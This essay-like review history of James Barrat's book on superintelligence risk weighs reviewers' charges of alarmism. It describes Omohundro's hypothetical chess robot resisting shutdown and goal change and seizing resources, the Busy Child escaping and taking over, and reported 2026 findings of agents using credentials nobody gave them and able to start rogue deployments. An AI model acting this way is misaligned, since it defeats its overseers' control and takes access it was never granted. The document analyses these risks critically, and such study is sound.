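# How James Barrat's Our Final Invention was received, and the charge that it was alarmist

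## The book and the argument that reviewers were judging

*Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* is a popular book about the danger that machines smarter than people could pose to humanity. Thomas Dunne Books, in New York, published it on October 1, 2013. Its author, James Barrat, was a documentary filmmaker, not an AI researcher. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he said he wrote it "to address the lack of public discourse about AI's downside".

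Some readers took the book as an overdue warning, while others thought it alarmist, meaning that it presented a danger as more likely, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Barrat made several claims, most of which others had made before him, and who was right depends a good deal on which claim is being judged.

### How a filmmaker came to the subject

By 2013 Barrat had spent about twenty years making films for National Geographic, the Discovery Channel, the BBC and public television. In *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, Danaylov (2013) credits him with *The Gospel of Judas*, which set ratings records for the National Geographic Channel in 2006, and a 2009 film about cave diving in the Bahamas. He came to AI through this work in 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for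 a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Kurzweil foresaw a "singularity", a period in which technology advances faster than people can understand it, and expected only good to come of it. Brooks thought robots would be allies. Clarke was gloomier. He told Barrat that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, and that once machines are smarter, the machines will steer it. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine, in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, that this went against everything he had thought about AI, and he began interviewing people who built it. Clarke prompted Barrat's doubts, and the Kurzweil interview contributed to the book mostly by giving him a view to argue against.

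### The argument in six steps

The first chapter is a story in which scientists watch a program they call the Busy Child rewrite its own code on a supercomputer. The program surpasses human intelligence, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. It then escapes and converts the Earth's matter, including people, into things it can use.

1. AGI is coming. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as a person across a broad range of tasks, as opposed to one skill such as chess. Barrat's support here is the people trying to build it and the money behind them. A human-level mind at the price of a computer, he argues, would be the most lucrative product in history.

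2. AGI can improve itself. This step belongs to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned in 1965, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity will also beat them at designing machines.

3. An intelligence explosion follows. The phrase is Good's too. It means a feedback loop in which a machine improves its own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier. The loop ends in superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every field, which Barrat calls artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

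4. The basic AI drives appear whatever the goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, claimed that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to protect itself, gather resources and improve itself. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a companion claim. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which means that a machine does not become kind by becoming clever.

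5. Human values are hard to specify. Here Barrat draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a small research group whose ideas the book relays. One of Barrat's own illustrations, among the passages in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, is a machine with orders to keep someone safe that locks the person in at home.

6. Extinction is therefore the likely default. The machine needs no hatred. In Yudkowsky's line, which Barrat quotes, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

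Good changed his mind about ultraintelligent machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually cut it. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, contains Barrat's best original reporting, on an unread biographical note from 1998 that Good's longtime assistant gave Barrat. In it Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note is good evidence of what he came to believe, but it adds little to the argument because it offers only one sentence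 of reasoning.

The claim about drives carries much of the weight, because without it a superintelligent machine with a harmless goal might simply be harmless. Omohundro made his case with a chess-playing robot, in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, works through what follows:

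- If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. It therefore has reason to stop them.
- If someone changes its goal, its future self will pursue something other than chess. It has reason to guard the goal it has.
- A more efficient algorithm improves every later game, which gives the robot reason to rewrite its own software and to treat any barrier against doing so as one more problem to solve.
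- Energy, matter and computing time help with chess, as they help with almost anything. Nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts against taking them from people.

Nobody programmed any of these behaviors. The robot would act, in Omohundro's phrase, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though it has no malice and no fear of death.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the argument supports careful design but doesn't prove doom. Barrat keeps this condition when he quotes Omohundro on the robot, but the publisher omits it from the jacket copy, writing that once AI reaches human level, "it will have survival drives much like our own". Barrat also adds feelings that the argument does not need. The prospect of turning itself off "agitates" his chess robot, and destruction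 makes it "downright angry". This seems inconsistent with his warning in the first chapter that reading human motives into machines is a dangerous habit.

Almost none of the argument was new in 2013. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that its foundations came from Good, Omohundro and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and he pointed to some 30 pages of endnotes. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) had already set out nearly all of it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for the Singularity Institute. Barrat's own contribution, as he presented it, was the nearer worry that people would misuse AI on the way to AGI, through surveillance, autonomous weapons and crime. A reviewer who attacked the main argument was therefore largely attacking MIRI's argument, though Barrat wrote it up differently. He opened with a story in which everyone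 dies, while Yudkowsky and colleagues declared an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling" and admitted that nobody could be very confident of human-level AI in the next few decades.

### Four claims that can be wrong separately

The book makes at least four claims that could be overstated independently: that AI could destroy humanity, that it probably will, that the danger is near, and that the final step will be fast. A reader can accept some of these and reject others.

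The claim of possibility is the most modest. It requires only that all six steps might hold, so a reader who puts the chance of that at one in a hundred can still agree with it.

Calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim than calling it possible. In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat calls it "not just possible, but likely if we do not begin preparing" with great care. This forecast is conditional, so he would not be proved wrong if people prepared well and survived. For comparison, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, around the time of Barrat's book. Respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That is an alarming figure from experts, but it falls short of "likely", and "bad" covers many outcomes besides extinction.

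The book's text and its packaging differ on how soon AI might match human intelligence. According to the jacket, AI could match and then surpass it "in as little as a decade", which from October 2013 means 2023. This is a claim about the earliest plausible date, though a casual reader might not take it that way. In the first chapter Barrat attributes a similar figure, "within a little more than a decade", to some of the people building AGI, and his own phrase is "perhaps within your lifetime". He was less cautious in interviews, and invited Smithsonian magazine's readers to imagine rival companies and nations with such machines "in as little as a decade". The publisher went furthest in its description for library catalogues, which has current developments leading to catastrophe "within the next few years" (record for Barrat's *Our final invention*, 2013). The median respondent to Bostrom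 and Müller's survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050.

Being wrong about the date would not settle whether the danger is real. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon.

The last claim concerns takeoff speed, meaning how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes hours or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. The Busy Child's takeoff is at the fast extreme, and the arithmetic behind it works. Each rewrite takes minutes and adds 3 percent to the program's intelligence, and the gains compound. To become a thousand times more intelligent, it needs *n* rewrites, where 1.03ⁿ = 1,000, so *n* is about 234. At twelve minutes each, that takes just under two days.

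That growth depends on each gain staying at 3 percent, however. If each gain were a fiftieth smaller than the one before (3 percent, then 2.94, then about 2.88), the program would level off at roughly 4.4 times its starting point, however long it ran. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that better AI does better AI research, but that the easiest improvements go first. They called the rate of improvement hard to estimate and gave reasons for thinking it would be high, including a possible glut of hardware on which to run many copies. The experts whom Bostrom and Müller polled expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is consistent with either a fast or a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff could still end badly, but it would give people longer to notice and respond.

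### AI research in 2013, and the experts who did not worry

Barrat was hard on experts who did not share his concern. On page 2 he writes of his conviction that "knowledgeable experts who did not question AI's safety at all were suffering from delusions". The words "at all" exclude experts who had considered the risk and judged it small or remote, but he still calls the others deluded when a reader might want him to answer their arguments. He gave Smithsonian magazine fairer reasons for experts' lack of concern: some thought human-level AI too distant to worry about, some held contracts with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and did not want to raise questions they considered political, and some shared the common human bias against believing in disasters.

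With the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, Barrat surveyed people who had attended AGI-11, a 2011 conference on AGI. He therefore knew that many of the people who took AGI most seriously agreed with him about the timing but not about the outcome. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports 60 replies from just over 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85 percent thought it would be a net positive for humankind. The survey was small, and the second question allowed only "true" or "false", so a respondent who saw a serious chance of disaster could still have answered "true".

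Few researchers were working on human-level AI at the time. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) described it as a core goal of the field since its beginning, but said it received "only a fraction of the field's efforts". According to AI Impacts, in *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, two linked AGI conferences in 2012 had 111 attendees. Even fewer people worked on the risks. Barrat described MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as "almost alone", although KCRW noted in its piece on the book that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees had launched a center on existential risk at Cambridge. Extinction by AI was rarely in the news. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) studied 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic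 about AI, with worry about losing control growing only in recent years. Many reviewers probably first met the argument in Barrat's book, so it is harder to tell whether they were judging the book or the idea.

The surviving evidence of the book's reception is uneven. Trade notices, which advise booksellers and librarians, are a fair guide to whether a book is readable but not to whether it is right. Press reviews show what persuaded educated outsiders, who could seldom check the technical claims. People close to the author or the subject could check them, but often had a stake in the answer. For example, two of the twelve endorsements on the publisher's page for Barrat's *Our Final Invention* come from people who had led MIRI under its present or former name. Technical objections bear most directly on whether Barrat was right, but many critics aimed them at AI risk in general and never mentioned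 him. Later mentions show that somebody remembered the book, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

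## What reviewers wrote in 2013 and 2014

Most reviewers liked the book. Accusations of alarmism are rare in the surviving reviews from 2013 and 2014, and they come from bloggers and ordinary readers, not the press. Reviewers' doubts were mostly about particular claims, such as how fast the takeoff would be, and several doubters recommended the book anyway.

### Trade and general notices

Kirkus Reviews (2013) posted its review on August 31, a month before the book's publication. The reviewer called the book an "oddly disturbing warning" and a "thoughtful account" of what worried a minority of AI's observers, and expressed no reservations. The reviewer also repeated some of Barrat's forecasts as if they were settled, writing that computers would "inevitably" exceed human intelligence, by factors of 100 and eventually thousands. The reviewer added that nobody was building friendliness into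 such machines. That was true of working systems, but the statement left out MIRI's attempts to find out how to do it.

Sid Perkins wrote in Science News that Barrat's "thoughtful treatment adds a dose of reality" to a subject most people knew from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Most of the review is summary. Perkins came closest to a reservation in calling human-level AI "an admittedly fuzzy milestone".

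The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books directly addressed whether the book was alarmist and concluded that it "does not read as a doomsday manuscript". Barrat did not forecast an inevitable catastrophe and urged only vigilance, the reviewer wrote, though it would be easy to group the book with prophecies of stock market crashes and climate disasters. The reviewer still considered AI potentially as dangerous as Ebola or plutonium. The review also recommended the book because most readers would lack the expertise to reach its conclusions themselves, which seems a good reason to read it but not to trust its forecasts.

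### Newspapers and magazines

The warmest press notice was a column in The Washington Post on December 18. Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that he had become "obsessed" with the subject and called the book an "indispensable wake-up call". He recommended it to anyone who planned to read just one book about frightening technology. Miller had interviewed Barrat for a podcast, and much of the column repeats what Barrat said there, including that a surprising number of highly placed people in AI kept "bug out" houses to flee to. The column names none of them. Miller also went well beyond the thousandfold intelligence of Barrat's Busy Child, describing machines "millions or trillions of times smarter than we are", though he added in parentheses that he meant processing power and what it makes possible.

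Ronald Bailey called the book "terrific" in *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, a review that Reason had published by mid-January 2014. Bailey thought Barrat had made a strong case that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades, and was convinced by the argument that a superintelligent machine could talk its way out of confinement. Bailey raised no real objection and concluded that even a cheerful technological optimist would have much to think about.

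In his Real Clear Technology review, *How the Human Race Goes and Gets Itself Killed*, Greg Scoblete admitted that the premise sounded like the product of too many *Terminator* screenings. He began as a skeptic but ended up finding the thesis "worrisomely plausible", partly because so many of the computer scientists in the book shared Barrat's concern. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Barrat chose whom to interview, and most respondents to his own AGI-11 survey had been optimistic.

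The Huffington Post (2013) included the book in a list of eight technology titles on December 23 and called it "such a necessary read" because Google and Facebook had spent the year hiring AI experts. The entry praises Barrat's "straightforward prose" and contains no criticism. The compiler commended another writer on the list for avoiding the "nightmarishly apocalyptic" but did not object to Barrat's apocalyptic subject.

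James C. Banks was the least persuaded of the press reviewers. In *Man vs. Machine*, in the Washington Examiner, Banks wrote that the book's main merit was that Barrat "manages to distance himself credibly from the fantasists who have preceded him". Banks thought the argument was not strong enough to justify storing weapons, but that it raised issues that deserved more attention than they got. Banks mainly doubted whether machines could be intelligent at all in the sense Barrat's argument needed. Even so, Banks preferred Barrat's predictions to Kurzweil's hopes of living indefinitely.

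These reviewers, nearly all favorable, disagreed about what Barrat had predicted. The Kirkus reviewer wrote that progress in computers "might" bring extinction, while Scoblete wrote that AI "likely will" reach the point of destroying all human life. Bailey wrote that Barrat considered Skynet, the murderous defense system of the *Terminator* films, "practically inevitable", but the New York Journal of Books reviewer denied that Barrat had forecast anything inevitable. Scoblete came closest to Barrat's forecast but left out its condition, that people fail to prepare. Bailey and the New York Journal of Books reviewer both recommended the book, but a reader who learned of it from Bailey would have had better grounds for calling it alarmist.

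Reviewers also found it hard to avoid mentioning films. Several credited Barrat with separating the subject from Hollywood's version of it, and Banks noted that Barrat's scenarios do not sound much like *Terminator*. Bailey nonetheless built a whole review around Skynet, and Miller mentioned the upcoming Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*. Most readers in 2013 had probably seen the danger depicted only in films.

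### Reviewers close to the subject

Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, reviewed the book for Scientific American's guest blog in *Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?* He disclosed at the start that he knew Barrat personally, had received a free advance copy in the hope that he would review it, was cited in the book, and was an unpaid research advisor to MIRI. The blog network published its contributors' own opinions, not the magazine's. Yahoo News reprinted the review, according to *New Review Of AI Risk Book Our Final Invention*, a short notice Baum wrote for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

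Baum thought that newcomers and experts alike would learn much from the book. He especially welcomed it as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he called "dangerously optimistic". He liked most that the interviews "humanize" the people who build AI, which he thought no other book did. But "Barrat is convinced that we're headed for trouble," he wrote. "I'm not so sure." He thought AI might turn out less transformative than Barrat expected, but that even a small chance of a major event deserved serious attention, and he rated the chance of such an event well above that of a major asteroid impact.

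In advance praise for Barrat's book, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of MIRI, called it "a thrilling detective story" and the best book yet on "the most important problem of the twenty-first century". Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, which helped start the modern environmental movement. Bill Hibbard, who had also written a book on superintelligent machines, praised how well Barrat explained the danger of mistakes in AI design to general readers.

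Muehlhauser's praise is good evidence that Barrat relayed MIRI's ideas in a form MIRI recognized, which matters for a popular book. But it is very weak evidence that the ideas are right, because Muehlhauser already believed them and ran an organization that stood to gain if others did too. Baum's ties are a reason to discount his compliments, but his criticisms ran against his interests, so "I'm not so sure" from an advisor to MIRI deserves more weight than it would from a stranger.

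The ties also appear in reviews that look independent. Miller told readers that people who feared AI "aren't cranks" and named Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, as his first example. Tallinn had also supplied a quotation for the book's jacket, so a reader who saw the jacket and then the column might have counted his support twice.

Reviewers praised the writing whether or not they were friends of Barrat. Baum liked the "clear, plain language". Among reviewers who declared no connection to Barrat, Scoblete found the book brisk, and the New York Journal of Books reviewer found it readable and not too technical.

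Two bloggers who knew something about computing, and declared no connection to Barrat, reached different conclusions about his argument. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), posted on December 16, found the book well researched apart from "a few goofs", such as a reference to Newton's second law of thermodynamics. The blogger had programmed mainframes with punch cards in the 1960s and remembered decades of failed forecasts, including Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that human-level machines were three to eight years away. The blogger remained "oddly ambivalent" but saw no reason why an intelligence explosion would not follow once machines reached human level.

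The Bayesian Investor blog published the most thorough review of the period on February 13, 2014. The reviewer knew Yudkowsky's writing well and considered the book a slightly better organized but less rigorous version of it. He or she thought the book's weakest claim was that AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI dismissed that idea as too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He also offered little to readers who expected the process to take years, or who put the chance of the first AGI conquering the world at 1 percent and wanted to know whether to worry.

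The blogger's broader complaint was that Barrat showed too little curiosity about why experts disagreed with him and treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In the blogger's experience, critics who ignored one step of Yudkowsky's argument had often considered and rejected another, and had concluded that the ignored step made no difference. The blogger thought Barrat handled disagreement about machines' goals in the same way. The blogger could imagine a superintelligent machine either following its instructions literally or working out what its makers had meant, and thought that Barrat, like most people, had jumped to the answer that suited his attitude.

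In one of the blogger's examples, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, denied that the company had an AGI project, but Barrat insisted that it must have one because it would want something like AGI. The blogger thought the obvious conclusion was that Google did not yet believe it had the skill. By the time the review appeared, Google had bought the AI company DeepMind. The purchase suggests that Barrat was right that Google wanted something like AGI, but it does not show that Google already had a project to build it.

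### The missing solutions

Baum's one serious criticism was that the book is "quite weak" on solutions. He counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do, and said that *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, had the same fault. Barrat does discuss remedies, and much of Bailey's review describes them: confining the machine, making the first AGI friendly, proving each new version safe before it helps to build the next, giving the machine components that die by default, merging people with machines, and abandoning whole fields of research. But Barrat raises several of these mainly to explain why they would fail, so a reader could finish the book knowing a good deal about remedies but not what they could do themselves.

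Other reviewers noticed the same gap but did not object to it. Bailey noted that Barrat ends with "no grand proposals" for regulation or a ban, and agreed with him that a ban would only drive the research underground, to rogue regimes and criminals. The New York Journal of Books reviewer took the lack of a program as a sign of balance. Baum, unlike Bailey, thought people could be stopped from building dangerous AI, since human extinction is in nobody's interest, and suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading might be a start.

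Miller added his own proposal, that President Obama use the next month's State of the Union address to set up a presidential commission on the "promise and perils" of AI. He wanted it to start a national debate and take the subject beyond a few hundred technology insiders. This was the most concrete political demand any of these reviewers made.

Barrat offered one hope, writing that survival might depend on building AGI with "something akin to consciousness and human understanding". On January 13, 2014, the Quicksilber blogger pointed out that some experts, such as the computer scientist Jeff Hawkins, argued nearly the reverse, that AI would not turn on its makers because it would lack human desires such as the wish for power. If Hawkins was right, Barrat's remedy could make the danger worse.

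### Who called it alarmist

Quicksilber's review is also the closest thing to an outright charge of alarmism from the book's first months. The blogger was persuaded that superintelligence would be risky, but less persuaded that it was feasible or near, and thought Barrat hyped advances and played down the difficulties. The blogger still called the book "thought-provoking and valuable", "even if its alarmism is overstated, as I suspect and hope".

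Ordinary readers used harsher words, mostly in later years. On Goodreads, a reader who gave the book two stars in April 2014 objected to its "doomsday proclamations" and felt that Barrat was playing on the reader's fears. Another, in 2016, found "fear mongering" in places but still called it the best book on the subject they had read. A third, in 2023, complained of a "pessimist-sensationalist" manner. Others disagreed, and one praised Barrat in 2015 for raising the alarm without hysteria. Of roughly 3,900 ratings, about 61 percent are four or five stars and 11 percent are one or two. The ratings cover more than a decade, so they are weak evidence of how readers felt in 2013.

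Gareth John (2016) made the fullest accusation in *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, a January essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He called the book a "rhetorical tract" and accused Barrat of "sensationalising" a preconceived ideology. John, a self-described layman, agreed that AI could lead to disaster and that people should be discussing it. He objected that Barrat posed as an investigator while arguing for a conclusion he had already reached.

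John's evidence is a string of quotations. Several are conditional, such as a line that unbound AGI is likely to kill everyone *if* it is self-aware and self-improving. Others support him better. Near the end of the book, Barrat writes of what might happen if "by some fluke" humanity avoids an intelligence explosion, which treats the explosion as close to certain. So John has a point about the tone, which in places goes beyond Barrat's stated thesis. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a later joint review of Barrat, Kurzweil and Bostrom for a US Air Force journal, Allison Berke also thought that Barrat drew "sinister conclusions" from corporate secrecy.

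### The 2023 reissue and the 2025 sequel

A second edition appeared in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. In a new preface, Barrat welcomed the many researchers who now shared his alarm and said he was frightened by how freely companies were releasing their systems. A decade had passed since the first edition, and the publisher's description on Boost Insights drops the original jacket's phrase "in as little as a decade". It claims instead that Barrat "predicted much of the artificial 'intelligence explosion'" then under way, which stretches the book's term to cover the spread of AI products. The publisher also reused the old praise from Miller, Muehlhauser and Science News.

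Barrat's sequel, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out on September 16, 2025. The promotional text on Goodreads calls it "neither alarmist nor naively optimistic", which suggests that someone expected it to be called alarmist. Tallinn and Omohundro endorsed Barrat again, though Omohundro added that he believed there were solutions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had written about the first book, thought AGI might still be decades away but agreed that "we are not prepared".

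Kirkus Reviews called Barrat's 2025 book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, a "gripping, unsettling critique". Its verdict on his work had barely changed in twelve years, but its description of the experts had. In 2013 it described a field dominated by enthusiasts, with a minority who disagreed, whereas in 2025 it said "many respected researchers" were sounding the alarm.

Not every reviewer was kinder to Barrat's 2025 book, *The Intelligence Explosion*. Publishers Weekly called it "an alarming horror story", complained that it included few alternative perspectives, and concluded that it "frightens more than it convinces". The San Francisco Chronicle covered it together with another new book, under a headline about both foretelling doom. The Publishers Weekly review was harsher than any of the 2013 trade reviews of *Our Final Invention*, but Barrat had become gloomier too. In 2013 he thought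 extinction was likely if people failed to prepare, and in 2025 he wrote that he didn't "think we're going to make it".

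## Objections that the book overstated the danger

Most of the people who praised *Our Final Invention* did not examine its argument closely. Three who did each objected to a different step. Gary Marcus doubted the basic AI drives, the Bayesian Investor blogger doubted Barrat's claims about speed, and James C. Banks doubted that machines could be intelligent in the relevant sense at all. Better-known skeptics were mostly responding to other people. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were answering Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so their arguments count against Barrat's book only where he made the same claims.

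### Whether a chess machine would want a spaceship

Marcus's essay on the book in The New Yorker in October 2013 was mostly friendly, and he thought Barrat had a strong case for being "at least a little worried". He objected to one part of that case, a remark Barrat had borrowed from Omohundro that a chess-playing robot might want to build a spaceship to get more resources for its chess. Marcus called this "glib", noting that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had never tried to acquire resources.

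Deep Blue is a weak counterexample. It could only choose chess moves and had no information about the world beyond the board, so it could not have sought resources whether Omohundro was right or wrong. Marcus also changed the claim slightly. Omohundro was talking about a chess robot that is "smart enough", but Marcus restated this as a robot smart enough to play chess, which requires much less intelligence.

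Marcus then partly withdrew the objection. He wrote that once machines can reprogram themselves, their goals might change, and that nobody could simply dismiss the risk that they would compete with people for resources. In Omohundro's argument, by contrast, the danger arises while the robot keeps its original goal, which it has reason to preserve.

There is better evidence now because AI systems work as agents that can use computers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge. In developers' tests, some agents also sometimes use files or passwords that nobody gave them.

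This makes Marcus's objection look weaker than it did in 2013, but it doesn't show that the drives are inherent in any capable machine with a goal. Companies train these agents on human writing and then reward them for finishing tasks, so an agent may have learned to cut corners. Taking a password to finish one job is also much narrower than gathering resources in general. Some models overstep more often than others, which suggests that training matters a good deal. That doesn't refute Omohundro either, since he claimed only that the drives would appear unless designers counteracted them. A fairer test would check whether agents with unrelated goals and no human examples to copy all behaved this way.

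### Hours or years

The Bayesian Investor blogger thought superintelligence within hours was the book's weakest claim and pointed out that other claims depend on it. It is fairly easy to imagine a machine taking over the world if it goes from human level to far beyond it in two days, because nothing else has time to catch up, but the machine will have rivals if the same process takes years.

The closest thing to a measurement came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the models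 would have improved at about 1.2 times their previous pace without that help.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

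Even the top of that range falls far short of Barrat's scenario, in which the Busy Child doubles its intelligence about every five hours. At Anthropic, the pace of research doubled, so a year's progress took about six months, and people were still in charge of the work. If the pace kept doubling every year, the next five years would run at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old rate and bring 62 years' worth of progress. That would be extraordinary, and perhaps very dangerous, but still the slower kind of takeoff that the blogger wanted Barrat to discuss.

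Barrat could reasonably reply that his two days begin only after a machine has overtaken people, whereas METR was studying machines that assist them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a much more worried reading of the same assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This matters because diminishing returns would stop the Busy Child. But METR could have missed a bottleneck, or one could appear later. The feedback loop that Good described has much more support than it had in 2013, but the two-day version is still based on a story.

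### Certainty, dissent and the 1 percent reader

The blogger also complained that Barrat dismissed critics without asking why they disagreed. Barrat was slightly more open to dissent than this suggests. In passages that John quotes, he allows that some people dismiss the subject out of "informed" belief, though he lists this after apathy and laziness. He also reports that only a minority of the AGI makers he had spoken with had read anything by MIRI, Omohundro or similar researchers. Ignorance of the argument explains some disagreement, but it doesn't explain why people who knew the argument well still rejected it.

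Barrat knew one of them, Ben Goertzel, who had run the AGI-11 poll with him and had once been head of research at MIRI's predecessor. Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* responds to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, not to Barrat, but he had been making the same objection for years. He accepts that nobody can rule out AGI killing everyone, but objects to the leap from there to the claim that it almost certainly will. One argument for the leap is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never care about people. Goertzel agrees, but replies that developers won't pick at random, because they will start with some version of human values and a machine meant to serve people.

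That is a good answer to the argument about random minds, but a weaker one to Barrat. His main worry was that many organizations were racing to build AGI "with insufficient safeguards", and a developer who tries to give an AGI human values can still fail.

As for the blogger's reader who puts the chance of the first AGI conquering the world at 1 percent, the arithmetic suggests that such a person should worry. About 7.2 billion people were alive at the time. If conquest meant that everyone died, a 1 percent chance of it comes to 72 million expected deaths:

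0.01 × 7,200,000,000 = 72,000,000

A 1 percent chance that AI kills all 7.2 billion people amounts to 72 million expected deaths, although in 99 cases out of 100 nobody would die. Serious concern therefore does not require near-certainty. Reducing the chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 7.2 million lives in expectation, which would justify a lot of research.

The 1 percent figure is itself a guess. If the true figure were one in a million, the same calculation would give 7,200 expected deaths, and many other problems would take priority. Multiplying by the world's population also makes almost any invented probability look important, so the number needs reasons behind it. Barrat could have reached far more readers by arguing that the chance of disaster was too high to ignore, instead of trying to convince them that it was likely.

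Nobody has since settled how likely the danger is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That judgment concerns particular models and gives little guidance about superintelligence.

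### Borrowed purposes

Banks objected in the Washington Examiner that the machines Barrat feared would only look intelligent. He argued that people learn about the world through their senses, while a machine will avoid a hot oven only to the extent that a human mind has told it to. Unless somebody invents a fully conscious machine, in his view, machines will have to get their "consciousness or drive" from people. He also thought that humans owe their success less to reasoning than to adaptability, creativity and thinking on their feet.

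The objection about creativity is out of date. Programs now learn a great deal from data and trial and error that nobody programmed into them. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had defeated people for generations, and they helped speed up AI research. If these systems still lack some kind of creativity, that lack wouldn't keep people safe. Banks's point about adaptability in the physical world is harder to judge from these results, because a machine that can write a proof might still be unable to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

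His claim that AI systems get their purposes from people still largely holds. People still decide what the systems are trained to do and which tasks they get, and nobody has shown that any of them is conscious. The Quicksilber blogger raised a related doubt, objecting that Barrat often calls future machines "self aware" although nobody knew how to program awareness. A machine plotting against humanity, the blogger argued, would seem to need to know that it and humans existed.

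But the argument about drives doesn't depend on machines being conscious or forming their own purposes. Omohundro's chess robot gets its goal from its makers, and the trouble comes from how well it pursues that goal. It has to represent the fact that people can switch it off, but it could do that without any inner experience. So even if Banks is right about where purposes come from, people could still be in danger. Barrat partly invited the objection, though, by writing about machines that wake up, get agitated and want their freedom.

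### Too clever to misunderstand

The most ambitious objection came from Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium of the AI society AAAI, tried to show that the usual disaster stories are incoherent. The nanny of the title is a machine with orders to make people happy, which it does by forcing everyone onto a drip of dopamine. Loosemore's argument runs roughly as follows:

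1. To do this against everyone's will, the machine must be intelligent enough to be unstoppable.
2. A machine that intelligent would know its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its calculations short.
3. Its programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake, which is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
4. The story works only if the machine ignores this evidence and treats its conclusion as beyond question.
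5. No coherent mind could know that it was fallible and act as if it were not. The machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it, which would also make it safe.

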